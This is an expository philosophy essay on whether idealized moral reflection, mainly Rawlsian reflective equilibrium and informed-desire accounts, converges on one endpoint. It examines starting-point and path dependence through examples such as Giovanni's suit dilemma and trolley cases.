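# Path dependence and non-convergence in idealized moral reflection

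## What reflection procedures are and what convergence would mean

People often suspect that some of their values are mistaken, or at least that they would hold different ones if they knew more and thought longer. Many philosophers and many writers on the long-term future therefore propose using an idealized process of thinking to decide what to value. A *reflection procedure* is any specified process that takes a person's or group's present values and returns revised ones. Its *endpoint* is the set of values it returns when it stops or when they no longer change. Reflection converges if it leads to the same endpoint regardless of people's starting views, the order in which they encounter arguments, and whom they talk to.

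Nobody knows how far moral reflection converges. The political philosopher John Rawls, who named the best-known reflection procedure "reflective equilibrium" in 1971, recognized this uncertainty from the start. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asked whether the ideal endpoint exists, whether there is only one, whether anyone could reach it, and whether a person's starting judgments or course of reflection affect where they end up. He set these questions aside as "far beyond our reach".

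A small case is enough to see what is at stake. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a man called Giovanni who holds three views:

- The rescue judgment: it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- The shop judgment: it is fine to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- The no-difference principle: nothing morally relevant separates these two situations.

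Any two of these views rule out the third, so Giovanni has to give one up to be consistent. He can decide that he must donate, that distance (or something like it) matters morally, or, less attractively, that he may let the child drown.

### Reflective equilibrium

*Reflective equilibrium* is a state in which someone's principles and judgments about cases fit together after mutual adjustment. The idea comes from logic. Nelson Goodman, in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of a 1955 book, argued that people justify a deduction by showing that it conforms to the general rules of inference. The rules must also fit the particular inferences that people accept, and either can be revised. Rawls credited Goodman and applied the same process of adjustment to justice.

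Rawls admitted only *considered judgments* into the process, meaning those a person makes with confidence, without fear or distress, and with nothing to gain either way. If Giovanni makes the shop judgment with the suit in his hands, he stands to gain from it and should leave it aside. His two remaining views are consistent and imply that he must donate, so the conflict is resolved before reflection starts. If he makes the same judgment about a stranger's suit, it passes Rawls's filter and the conflict remains. Some philosophers would admit any opinion, and Knight cites David Lewis as an example in *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

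*Reflective Equilibrium* (Cath 2016) divides what happens next into three stages. First, Giovanni lists his initial judgments. Then he looks for principles that would account for them, such as the principle that one must prevent a death whenever doing so takes little sacrifice. Finally, because that principle clashes with his judgment about the shop, he revises one or the other, and he carries on until nothing clashes.

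How much he has to consider depends on the version of the method. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, he looks only at principles close to what he already thinks and smooths out irregularities. He might add an exception for distant strangers and stop there. Even this can change minds. Norman Daniels, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, gives the example of rationing medical care by age. Many people reject it at first because they think of age as being like race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that treats the old differently creates no inequality between persons if it applies over whole lives.

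*Wide* reflective equilibrium is far more demanding. Giovanni would have to consider every principle he could plausibly come to accept, all the philosophical arguments for those principles, and his other relevant beliefs, such as those about why a child in front of him moves him more than one he reads about, or whether aid reaches its intended recipients. His views might change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim at this version but doubted that anyone could complete it.

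Writers also use "reflective equilibrium" in two easily confused senses. Rawls described a provisional state in which everything fits for now but a new case or argument could upset it. Carlsmith means the stable end of the whole process, after which no further argument would change anything. Differences between provisional equilibria are unremarkable, since Giovanni may simply have read different things by Friday than he had by Monday. A difference that would remain after he had read everything is a harder problem. Nobody has observed a person who has read everything, so the evidence about such differences has to be indirect.

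### Idealized selves and long deliberations

Some procedures start from a single person and are used to work out what a better-placed version of that person would value. *Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that what is valuable for you is whatever you would value after some idealization, and that it is valuable because you would value it. On this view, your idealized attitudes create the value. If your idealized self merely noticed a value that already existed, its attitudes would only be evidence of that value.

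The improvement might consist of full information, a more vivid imagination, freedom from bias, greater coherence, or some mixture. Different improvements can lead to different conclusions. In Carlsmith's example, Giovanni would give up the no-difference principle if he had to give up something. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Denny, is about to buy a grand piano with $10,000 that could save several lives, but he would donate the money if he pictured those lives vividly. If Giovanni imagined things that vividly, he might well give up the shop judgment instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) applies this kind of idealization to all of humanity. An AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought longer.

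In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment and a strategy. His favourite environment is a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser, simulated conversations with living or dead philosophers, and the means to run copies of oneself through different lives. The strategy is what the person does there, including which questions they ask, which experiments they run, and when they stop. Some people would protect the convictions they arrived with, while others would put off forming any for as long as possible.

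Groups can reflect too. On a small scale, Knight describes philosophers who revise their theories of justice in light of surveys or interviews with the public. A much larger proposal is the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, once safe, would deliberate about its values before making irreversible choices. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Toby Ord's description of it in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*, Ord wrote of centuries or more, and William MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years. People taking part in such a reflection would face Giovanni's dilemma as a policy question about how much comfortable people owe to children far away.

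### How convergence can fail

Suppose that Giovanni settles his conflict by dropping whichever view he trusts least, which for him is the no-difference principle. His sister holds the same three views but has never felt comfortable in expensive shops, so she trusts the shop judgment least and drops that instead. Both have followed the same rule correctly, and they now disagree. This is *starting-point dependence*, meaning that the endpoint depends on the views someone holds before reflection, including how firmly they hold them.

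Under a different rule, he takes up his views one at a time and keeps each one that fits with what he has already accepted. He then has to reject whichever view comes last, however sure of it he was. If he thinks first about the drowning child and then about the no-difference principle, he ends up donating. If he thinks about the shop second instead, he ends up believing that distance matters. This is *path dependence*, which means that the endpoint depends on the route, for example on the order in which he meets the arguments.

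Real people are less mechanical, but something similar could happen to them. Gloor suggests a model in which people grow more attached to a principle each time they reach equilibrium with it in place, so the principles they met early become hard to give up. He also proposes that someone with access to his retreat could test this by running a copy of themselves that read Derek Parfit or Peter Singer later than they did, and seeing what it values. Carlsmith raises the possibility that even someone who eventually reads every book and has every experience would end up with different values if they had done it all in another order.

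Who takes part in the reflection also matters, and Daniels remarks that how conclusive a deliberation is may depend on it. In Gloor's retreat, no choice of company would be neutral. Years alone could distort a person's judgment through loneliness, while any companions would influence it, because the person would want to impress them or would sympathize with what they care about.

The procedure itself also has settings, such as Rawls's filter on judgments, which the example of Giovanni and the suit illustrated, and the weight given to a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. In science, one could choose the weighting that most often leads to true theories. Carlsmith points out that an idealizing subjectivist has no such check, because on that view the procedure determines what is right. Other settings seem merely technical, such as how long the reflection lasts, how many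 copies of a person take part, and how an AI adviser words its summaries.

Finally, reflection might never settle. Giovanni decides that he must donate, then realizes that the same reasoning applies to his next holiday and the one after that, and goes back to thinking that distance matters. A month later he rereads the argument that distance cannot matter and finds it as convincing as before. If he keeps switching between these views forever, his reflection has no endpoint in the strict sense, and any values he reports will depend on when someone asks him. Gloor thinks this is a real danger for people who stay open-minded and wait for the answer to become obvious.

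### One person, many people, many procedures

People often confuse three questions about convergence, and notation helps to separate them. P(s, r) denotes the endpoint that procedure P returns for someone with starting views s on a run r. A run includes the order in which they encounter arguments, the people they reflect with, and every other chance event along the way.

- *Intrapersonal convergence*: would one person with one starting point reach the same endpoint on every run? That is, does P(s, r) stay the same as r varies?
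- *Interpersonal convergence*: would different people reach the same endpoint? Here s varies.
- *Convergence across procedures*: would different reasonable reflection procedures return the same endpoint from the same start? Here P varies.

A procedure can converge in one sense but not in another. When Giovanni drops the view he trusts least, he reaches the same endpoint whatever the order, but he still disagrees with his sister. Under the step-by-step rule, the siblings agree whenever they take the views in the same order, but either may reach a different endpoint if the order changes. One sibling with fixed starting views may also get different results from the two rules.

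Rawls assumed that people in reflective equilibrium would hold roughly the same principles, or else would divide along a few traditional lines. Daniels recounts that in *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls gave up the suggestion that everyone might arrive at one wide equilibrium. On his later view, free people who reason well about complex matters from different experience will go on holding different philosophies and religions, though they may still agree on some political principles for their own reasons. This change concerns convergence between people and leaves open whether each person would reach the same equilibrium if they repeated the process.

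Agreement within a group is especially easy to misread. Suppose Giovanni and two friends discuss what share of income people like them owe to distant children. Giovanni starts at 0 per cent, Anna at 4 and Ben at 12. The first speaker proposes their own figure. The second persuades everyone to adopt the midpoint between that figure and their own, the third does the same with the new figure, and all three sincerely accept the result. They settle on 7 per cent if Ben speaks last, 5 if Anna does and 4 if Giovanni does.

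Each of these discussions ends in complete agreement. An observer who watched only one would see three people with different views reason their way to a common answer, and would naturally take this as a sign that they were bound to reach it. To find out, the observer would have to send the same people back to the beginning and let them talk in a different order. Researchers can approximate this with small groups by giving similar groups the same question. But a long reflection would happen only once, and humanity's agreement at the end would not be enough alone to tell anyone whether a second attempt would have ended in the same place.

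Convergence also comes in degrees. Carlsmith expects that few of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. Similarly, Giovanni's idealized selves might disagree about the suit even if nearly all of them would pull the child out of the water. How much their disagreement matters depends on the choice he faces, because it has little bearing on whether to rescue the child but makes a large difference to his bank account.

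### What follows for moral truth

*Moral realism* is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, and *moral antirealism* is the view that there are not. If realism is true, there is a fact about whether Giovanni may buy the suit. Two endpoints that disagree about it cannot both be correct, so a procedure that can return either one can be wrong. Realists would then lose a reason to trust the procedure, but this would not refute realism. Rawls suggested in 1974 that if people failed to converge after wide reflection, there would be no objective moral truths. Cath finds it hard to see how disagreement supports that conclusion, and he notes that scientific method also leads people to false beliefs when their evidence is misleading.

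For an antirealist, there is no independent fact for the endpoints to match. If every run led Giovanni to the same values, he could still think of his idealized values as something to discover, and of his present views as possibly mistaken about them. If the runs led to different values, there may be no further fact about which endpoint is really his. Gloor calls such values *under-defined*. He compares moral inquiry to looking at mountains through fog. A realist expects to see a single mountain when the fog lifts, whereas an antirealist may find several and have to pick one or stay undecided. Some antirealists would not mind this much, particularly if the endpoints agreed on the decisions these antirealists had to make soon.

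Convergence would not prove moral realism either. People might converge because they share a biology, or because some argument persuades everyone who encounters it, whether or not it is sound, a possibility that worries Carlsmith.

Whether reflection converges is especially important for *lock-in*, an arrangement that makes some values or rules very hard to change for a very long time. If the endpoint of a reflection procedure depends on the order of the arguments, who takes part and the procedure's settings, then whoever fixes those may also be choosing the values. Making a procedure permanent may therefore not be much safer than making an outcome permanent, even though it seems to leave the values open.

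## Philosophical arguments that reflective equilibrium has more than one endpoint

Critics of Rawls have argued since the 1970s that two people could carry out reflective equilibrium without a mistake and still end up with different values. One reason is starting-point dependence, since people begin with different views and mutual adjustment may be too conservative to remove the differences. An independent reason is path dependence. When two commitments clash, the method doesn't determine which one to give up or which clash to deal with first, so even a single person could reach different endpoints depending on those choices.

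In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) divides the critics roughly this way. He also points out that convergence between people requires convergence within each person. If Giovanni could reach two different endpoints from the same start, he and his sister would have no single endpoint to share.

### Starting views that survive adjustment

Peter Singer objected to Rawls's method in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974). He argued that if a moral theory is valid because it fits someone's considered judgments, its validity depends on whose judgments it is tested against. Two societies with different settled judgments could then each have a valid theory without either being mistaken, which Singer called subjectivism.

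The argument behind the complaint has four steps:

1. In reflective equilibrium, a principle or argument changes someone's values only if they find it more convincing than the judgments it conflicts with.
2. A judgment that someone holds firmly, and that fits most of their other beliefs, will usually win such conflicts.
3. People start with different judgments of this kind.
4. So two people can both follow the method correctly and still disagree at the end.

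Defenders of reflective equilibrium accept the first step. Knight, for instance, grants that even the most powerful principle has no influence on people who never come to agree with it in their own judgments. Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief matches how credible the belief is. People can be very confident of beliefs they absorbed from a prejudiced upbringing, and making those beliefs consistent with one another may not make them any less prejudiced.

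Norman Daniels argued in 1979 that moral disagreements become more tractable in wide reflective equilibrium, where people also bring in background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work. These theories need some independent support. Knight gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and who defends a principle to that effect by adding that nobody is responsible for their choices. Her argument is circular if she denies responsibility only because she wants nobody to be badly off. But if she has independent reasons from the metaphysics of free will, an opponent who accepts those reasons has some cause to move towards her principle, even though he never shared her original conviction.

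This mechanism can produce convergence, and it answers the objection that reflective equilibrium can only refine what people already think. But it can resolve only disagreements that depend on background theories. Giovanni and his sister could agree about free will, psychology and the effectiveness of aid, and still differ over how much of their own comfort they must give up for a stranger. At that point, Daniels can offer them a further theory only if one of them finds it convincing for reasons the other shares.

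Some philosophers let reflection depart much further from the starting views. Michael DePaul allows for moral conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and adopts values discontinuous with their old ones. Knight defends this "radical" version in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* and considers it closer to what Rawls had in mind than the conservative version that critics attack. On this version, the second step of the argument fails because people can give up even firmly held views.

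If reading Nietzsche can overturn a person's values, it may matter a great deal whether they read him before or after Marx. In *Considered Judgment* (1996), Catherine Elgin instead gives initially tenable commitments a presumption in their favour, so that nobody can achieve coherence just by ignoring whatever does not fit. This presumption probably makes the order of reflection matter less, but it also preserves more of the differences people started with. Defenders of reflective equilibrium who try to remove dependence on the starting point therefore risk strengthening dependence on the path, and vice versa.

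### Kelly and McGrath's test

*Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, gives the most careful version of the complaint about starting points. They address people who think there are ethical truths not of our own making. Freivogel notes that they grant, for the sake of argument, that each person would reach a single endpoint, and deny only that different people would reach the same one.

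Kelly and McGrath judge a method by what happens when someone carries it out flawlessly. It would be a serious objection to the method if that person could end up with an *unreasonable* belief. Neither bad luck nor carelessness would explain that result, so the fault would have to lie in the method. The possibility of ending up with a false belief is no objection, because a false belief can still be reasonable. For example, a detective who weighs all the evidence properly will still accuse the wrong man if the culprit has planted evidence well enough, and no better way of weighing it would have prevented her mistake.

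They then describe someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He makes this judgment calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain, so it counts as a considered judgment by Rawls's criteria. He reflects, finds principles that fit it, and adjusts his other views until everything is consistent. He is now in reflective equilibrium, but his belief about random killing is as unreasonable as it was at the beginning. Reflective equilibrium is therefore not enough to make a belief reasonable.

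They propose admitting only judgments that a person is justified in holding before reflection starts. The random killer would then have to leave his judgment out. But this puts much of the justification outside the method, since something other than coherence has to explain why some starting judgments are justified and others are not.

McPherson (2015), in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, adds starting points that are odd in form as well as content. Someone might sincerely judge that pain is bad except on future Tuesdays, an example that goes back to Derek Parfit. Someone else might deny that if A is morally better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C. Rawls's filter would let both judgments through if the people who held them were calm and confident. The filter also excludes judgments from which a person stands to gain, so it excludes what oppressed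 people think about their own oppression, an objection Kelly and McGrath had also raised.

Most defenders of reflective equilibrium oppose excluding unreasonable judgments in advance. They say this would require epistemic and moral standards, which people are meant to work out during the reflection, with all the relevant theories in front of them. Knight compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, whose findings are unreasonable even though he appears to follow scientific procedure. T. M. Scanlon similarly argues that one can accept that somebody has searched conscientiously for equilibrium and still deny that they are justified in believing the result.

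These replies avoid the conclusion that the random killer's belief is justified, but they do so by accepting Kelly and McGrath's main point. If conscientious reflection does not guarantee that a belief is justified, something else must determine whether it is.

Filtering out unreasonable starting judgments would exclude the random killer and perhaps the man who discounts Tuesdays, but it would do little to bring Giovanni and his sister closer together. They hold the same three views and differ only in how firmly they hold them, and no plausible filter would count one of them as unreasonable for feeling less at home in expensive shops. A filter strict enough to leave only one permissible set of starting judgments would settle most moral questions before anyone began to reflect. McPherson makes a similar criticism of the proposal that people should start from reasonable judgments and revise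 them in reasonable ways. He says that almost everyone agrees with this, and that the dispute is over which judgments and revisions are reasonable.

### Differences that arise during adjustment

Now suppose that the starting views are fixed and perfectly sensible. Freivogel takes an example from a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on trolley cases. A woman makes three judgments:

- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
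- A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five.
- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man into the trolley's path to save the five.

She then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It fits her views about the judge and the bridge but conflicts with her view about the switch. Consistency alone does not determine whether she should drop that view, drop the principle, or add an exception to the principle for redirecting an existing threat.

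Thomson herself resolved the conflict both ways. In 1985 she tried to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley, and in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she argued that he may not. Her change of mind is weak evidence of path dependence, because she may have found a better argument. But it shows that a careful philosopher can accept each resolution at different times while considering much the same cases.

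Later reflection could correct a single arbitrary choice, so the endpoint depends on the route only if early choices influence later ones. Suppose, for example, that the woman gives up her judgment about the switch. The principle now fits everything she believes, and she grows confident in it. When she later hears about a pilot who steers his crashing plane towards a less crowded street, she applies the principle and condemns him. Had she thought about the pilot first, she might have felt sure that steering was permissible. She would then have had two firm judgments against the principle and would probably have rejected it.

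Daniel Bonevac developed this kind of objection in *Reflection Without Equilibrium* (2004), drawing on formal theories of belief revision. According to Freivogel, Bonevac and McPherson trace path dependence both to the order of the steps and to the possibility that several adjustments are equally admissible at one step. McPherson argues that if the outcome depends substantially on the route, there may be no fact about what a person would believe in wide reflective equilibrium, only facts about what they would believe if they reached it by a particular route.

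He also questions whether errors will disappear once a person has considered every argument. Reflective equilibrium lets people revise their views however they are disposed to, and their dispositions can be strange. His character Joe notices a conflict in his views about capital punishment, responds by forming a new belief about the moral value of art, and considers this perfectly reasonable. Ordinary people have a milder form of the problem. Many are attracted to the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely, and they may reject a sound argument against it but accept a bad one for it. So two people who have read the same things may draw different lessons from them.

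McPherson thinks it very plausible that different sequences of arguments would lead the same person to theories that do not even resemble one another. He supports this with experiments in which people judged pairs of moral cases differently depending on which they saw first. These experiments give only limited support for his claim, because an effect on two judgments made minutes apart might vanish over a long reflection, especially since a person in wide equilibrium would know about order effects. Knight replies along these lines that such a person could compensate for them. But it is not obvious how she could, because learning that the order of the cases influenced her verdict would give her a reason to distrust it without showing her which order would have led to the right one.

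It therefore seems safe to conclude that reflective equilibrium permits path dependence, but it is much less clear that the endpoints would be far apart. Freivogel complained that the critics had at best drawn on general theories of belief change rather than a precise model of the method itself, so he turned to computer simulation.

According to Scanlon, someone who finds that another person has reached a different equilibrium should ask where their reasoning diverged. The two may have started with different judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles. At each difference, the person should ask who made the better decision, and change their own view if the other did.

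In the trolley example this could work well. If the woman could discuss the cases with a version of herself who had thought about the pilot first, both would probably agree that the order was irrelevant, and they could reconsider all the cases together. They might reach a shared view, or each might still prefer her own decision, partly because she is now judging it with values that the decision helped to form. Scanlon accepts that some comparisons will not show either view to be better. He says that someone who is content with the decisions that led to both equilibria should conclude that the two views are equally justified, and that this conclusion is as objective as the conclusion that one is better. This is a good answer to the charge of relativism, but it gives up the claim that there is only one endpoint.

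### When the rules of inference are open to revision

The woman in the trolley example could tell when her views clashed. Woods (2018), in *Against Reflective Equilibrium for Logical Theorizing*, considers people who cannot take that ability for granted because they are using reflective equilibrium to decide which logic to accept, as Goodman originally did.

A logician has general beliefs about which forms of argument are valid, and she also has judgments about particular arguments. Suppose her general beliefs predict that a certain argument is valid, but she judges it to be invalid. Woods lists four ways in which she could remove the tension:

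- She can revise the general beliefs that led to the prediction.
- She can stop treating her judgment about the argument as evidence.
- She can give up her belief that the general beliefs predict the argument's validity.
- She can give up her belief that the prediction conflicts with her judgment.

The last two are available if every part of logic is open to revision, because beliefs about what follows from what, and about what conflicts with what, are themselves beliefs about logic. Both options look like cheating, and Woods compares them to a plumber who sees water spreading over the floor and insists that the pipe is fine. But these beliefs are attractive candidates for revision, because dropping them leaves almost everything else untouched. Woods calls this the *degrees of freedom problem* and credits Crispin Wright with raising it first.

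He considers several repairs. One is to define "prediction" strictly, as whatever the logician can derive from the rules she accepts. But applying this definition requires a theory of derivation, which she could also revise. Another is to forbid *ad hoc* revisions, which solve the problem at hand and explain nothing else. But what a revision explains also depends on logic, so she could change her mind about which revisions are *ad hoc*. A third is to protect whatever seems immediately obvious. But the obvious answer is often wrong, and can still seem obvious to people who know the explanation, as in well-known puzzles like the Monty Hall problem about switching doors in a game show.

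Woods proposes a constraint he calls *logical partisanhood*, under which people should revise their logic only if the revision looks no worse than keeping their current logic, both from their present point of view and from the revised one. This stops a logician from denying the prediction and also ceasing to regard the denial as *ad hoc*, because the change is badly *ad hoc* by her present standards. Woods combines the constraint with theoretical virtues other than coherence, and he admits that the result hardly counts as reflective equilibrium. He also concedes that a series of steps, each acceptable when taken, might still lead the logician back to where she started.

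Woods thinks that most applications of reflective equilibrium escape the problem, because people reflecting about justice, for example, hold their logic fixed. That settles what counts as a contradiction, but wide reflective equilibrium leaves many other standards open to revision. McPherson gives the example of Joshua Greene, who argued from psychology that people's characteristic judgments about rights and duties are after-the-fact rationalizations. Someone who accepts Greene's argument will stop counting those judgments as evidence, while someone who rejects it will keep counting them and may cite them against his conclusion. The two then disagree about both ethics and how to settle their disagreement. Neither is as badly off as the logician, who can deny that there is any conflict to settle, but their views could still diverge early and stay apart.

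A moral version of Woods's constraint would make this less likely to happen by accident, because nobody could drift into new standards that their present standards condemn. But since every change would have to be acceptable by a person's present standards, people who began with different standards would find it harder to converge. Like Elgin's presumption in favour of initial commitments, the constraint limits path dependence but risks entrenching the starting point.

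### Whether several equilibria are a problem

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with having several endpoints. David Lewis wrote in the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983) that philosophers share the task of finding out which equilibria can withstand examination, and that each philosopher then has to "come to rest at one or another of them". Elgin likewise holds that more than one system of beliefs may be acceptable. Such pluralism does not imply that every system is acceptable, since many would fail under examination.

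How much there is to accept depends on what the systems disagree about. Folke Tersman (1993) says that two systems *differ* if one contains a belief that the other lacks, and that they are *incompatible* if one contains a belief that the other implies is false. If Giovanni has views about the treatment of insects and his sister has none, their systems differ but can be combined. They can't combine their systems if he thinks that he must donate the price of the suit and she thinks that he need not. A moral realist can say that both are justified but must add that at least one of them is wrong. Pluralism allows that both reasoned well, but it doesn't help Giovanni decide whether he must donate the money.

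Tersman has defended reflective equilibrium for decades and still regards the lack of convergence as the most troubling objection to it. Tersman (2018) surveys the debate and concludes that none of the recent criticisms is decisive. In *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, Tersman (2024) argues that any assessment of the method depends on how its users should respond when they learn that others disagree, a question they have neglected.

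If Giovanni may ignore his sister's equally careful reflection, their two equilibria are stable and the objection stands. If her disagreement ought to make him less confident, he has another consideration to take into account and was not yet in full equilibrium. Scanlon and Tersman both favour taking known disagreement into account in this way. Doing so would probably reduce some differences, but it might also leave brother and sister equally unsure, so that they agree in a sense but neither has an answer.

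Path dependence makes disagreement harder to deal with. Giovanni can sometimes discount his sister's view by finding fault with her starting judgments. He cannot do that with the view he would have reached if he had met the same arguments in a different order, because he would have started from the same judgments. He has to take that disagreement seriously, even though he cannot ask his hypothetical self where their reasoning diverged and can only guess at the reasons.

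Scanlon's best-known defence of reflective equilibrium is that it has no real alternatives, because a person seeking wide equilibrium would also consider the arguments for every rival method. McPherson replies that this does not rule out alternatives. People who think coherence justifies beliefs can similarly account for the evidence of the senses, by pointing out that most of us believe our senses are reliable, but it does not follow that nobody could hold a different theory of justification. Scanlon concedes that reflective equilibrium conflicts with any method that singles out a privileged class of judgments in advance, so alternatives evidently exist.

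In 1974, Peter Singer suggested that our judgments about particular cases may well be left over from abandoned religions and from customs that once helped groups to survive. He thought it might be best to forget these judgments and start again from axioms that are as close to self-evident as possible. This would remove one source of variation in where reflection ends, but people can disagree about what is self-evident just as they disagree about trolley cases. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher whose method Singer was defending against Rawls's interpretation, looked for such axioms for much of his life. He ended up with two principles that he could not reconcile: it is rational to pursue one's own good, and it is rational to pursue the good of everyone.

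## Idealized selves and extrapolated volition

Sidgwick also suggested working out what is good for a person by asking what she would desire if she could perfectly foresee what each option would be like, including how it would feel. Later philosophers turned this into theories on which an informed version of you determines what is good for you. These theories rely on facts, which are less open to dispute than moral principles. Giovanni and his sister can agree on the price of the suit and on what the money would do elsewhere. But several critics have argued that the order and form in which people receive facts can change what they end up wanting, so these theories may have the same trouble as reflective equilibrium.

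### What an informed self would want

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt criticized reflective equilibrium and proposed a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this procedure, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt took from real therapy only the parts that confront people with facts and logic. He considered a desire rational if it would survive this treatment. Someone who has feared dogs since one bit him at age five might lose the fear by reminding himself, whenever he met a dog, how few of them bite.

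Peter Railton's version, from 1986, uses two selves. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and circumstances, and asks what this adviser would want the real Lonnie to want. The answer is clear fluids. Railton needs the adviser because what an informed person wants for herself is often no use to her uninformed self. A woman who knew everything about a city would not need a guidebook, but she might well want her uninformed self to buy one.

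Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Rawls, John Harsanyi and R. M. Hare among the many philosophers who have developed or endorsed accounts of this kind. He treats these accounts as forms of idealizing subjectivism, so if the informed self could have turned out differently, no further fact about the person's good would show which version was right.

### Sampling one life after another

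David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can move someone differently depending on how they are presented. Statistics about a famine and a film about one family may cover the same deaths. Choosing the most vivid presentation does not solve the problem, because vivid pictures of a drowning child and of a life spent giving everything away would move her toward opposite choices. Velleman added that a person could not know everything unless her mind changed greatly. Many different changes would make this possible, and the resulting people might have different desires, so there may be no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything.

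Brandt saw part of the problem. As *Brandt's Instrumentalism* recounts, he conceded that people cannot hold every feature of their options adequately in mind at once. He told them to do their best and accepted that they would fall short of ideal rationality. But if a person has to consider the facts in turn, some of them must come first. A bigger mind could consider them all at once, but someone would have to decide how to enlarge it, which raises Velleman's problem again.

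Learning what whole lives are like is harder still. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, partly because some of the information comes only from living through an experience. Suppose, then, that the idealized self samples each possible life from the inside. She can do this in two ways:

- In the *serial* version, she remembers the earlier lives while living the later ones. Sobel's example is the first kiss. Someone who has already experienced many of them can no longer find out what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anyone.
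- In the *amnesia* version, she forgets each life before starting the next, so each one feels as it would to the person living it. But she may judge the lives differently at different points in the process, and something has to determine which of her judgments counts.

In the serial version, the endpoint depends on the route almost by design. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order gives the later lives a different background. Forgetting each life before the next begins keeps the earlier lives from affecting the later ones, but it postpones the difficulty until the lives are compared. A woman might think a nun's life is best while she is living it, and think the same of a gambler's life while she is living that. When she regains all her memories, she still has to evaluate both lives from some perspective, which could be the nun's, the gambler's or her original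 one.

In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and rejects its assumption that the idealized judge must never err. He argues that no agent could meet that standard, because one can always construct a life whose value depends on a question that no computation can answer. This would be a good reply if the judge were estimating something independent of her, but if her preferences are what make a life good, she has no independent value to approximate. If considering lives in a different order then changes her ranking, each order gives a different standard, and tolerating small errors does not help to choose between them.

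Another reply that Gwern discusses has the judge compare lives in pairs, with a points system to deal with ties. If she ranks them only by how satisfying they felt, different judges who relived the same experiences could well agree, because each would be reporting a fact about the life, just as several people might report which of two recorded notes was louder. For someone who cares about things other than how her life feels, such as whether her marriage rests on a deception, agreement among the judges isn't guaranteed.

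Connie Rosati's 1995 objection concerns the idealized adviser's personality. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts choosing a life with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but deciding whether to become sympathetic or stubbornly insensitive means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives from the inside, the adviser would have to be so adaptable that she might have no stable character on which to base a preference. If she does have a definite character, the actual person may not care what she thinks. An adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless remark hurts, but a tactless woman may be as unmoved by the adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate would be by the cravings of an imaginary self who loves it.

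Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the adviser is puzzling, but not that she is impossible. He also notes that the objection applies only to accounts that require knowing everything. An account could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. This adviser is recognizably human, but the order in which she learns things matters more, because someone with a limited memory and lifespan will never read all the books, and the ones she reads first affect which ones she reads next. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the full-information view by counting a person's ideals about who to be among her motivations, so that the adviser would have to respect them. This helps if the person's ideals are settled, but less if she acquires them while becoming informed.

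### Why a subjectivist should idealize at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why a subjectivist should appeal to the desires of informed selves rather than actual ones. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, improving someone's information makes sense if her desires track a value that exists independently of them. A subjectivist denies that they do, and so needs another reason to prefer her informed desires to her actual ones.

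One defense of idealization is that it gives more plausible verdicts, but Enoch replied that a theory needs some rationale besides fitting the verdicts people already wanted. Another is that people in practice try to learn more before they trust their desires, but he thought they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to discover. He allowed that a subjectivist is in a better position if she admits that she is revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it.

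Sobel, who had attacked full-information accounts in the 1990s, later offered a reason for idealizing that he thought Enoch had missed. He argued that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable, wants the marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would get. On this view, the idealization does track independent facts, but they are ordinary facts about what the option would be like, and her response to them still determines its value.

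He compared this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure she was equally hungry each time. The tester would also vary the order, in case that morning's toothpaste spoiled the first flavour. The tester could do all this without knowing her favourite in advance.

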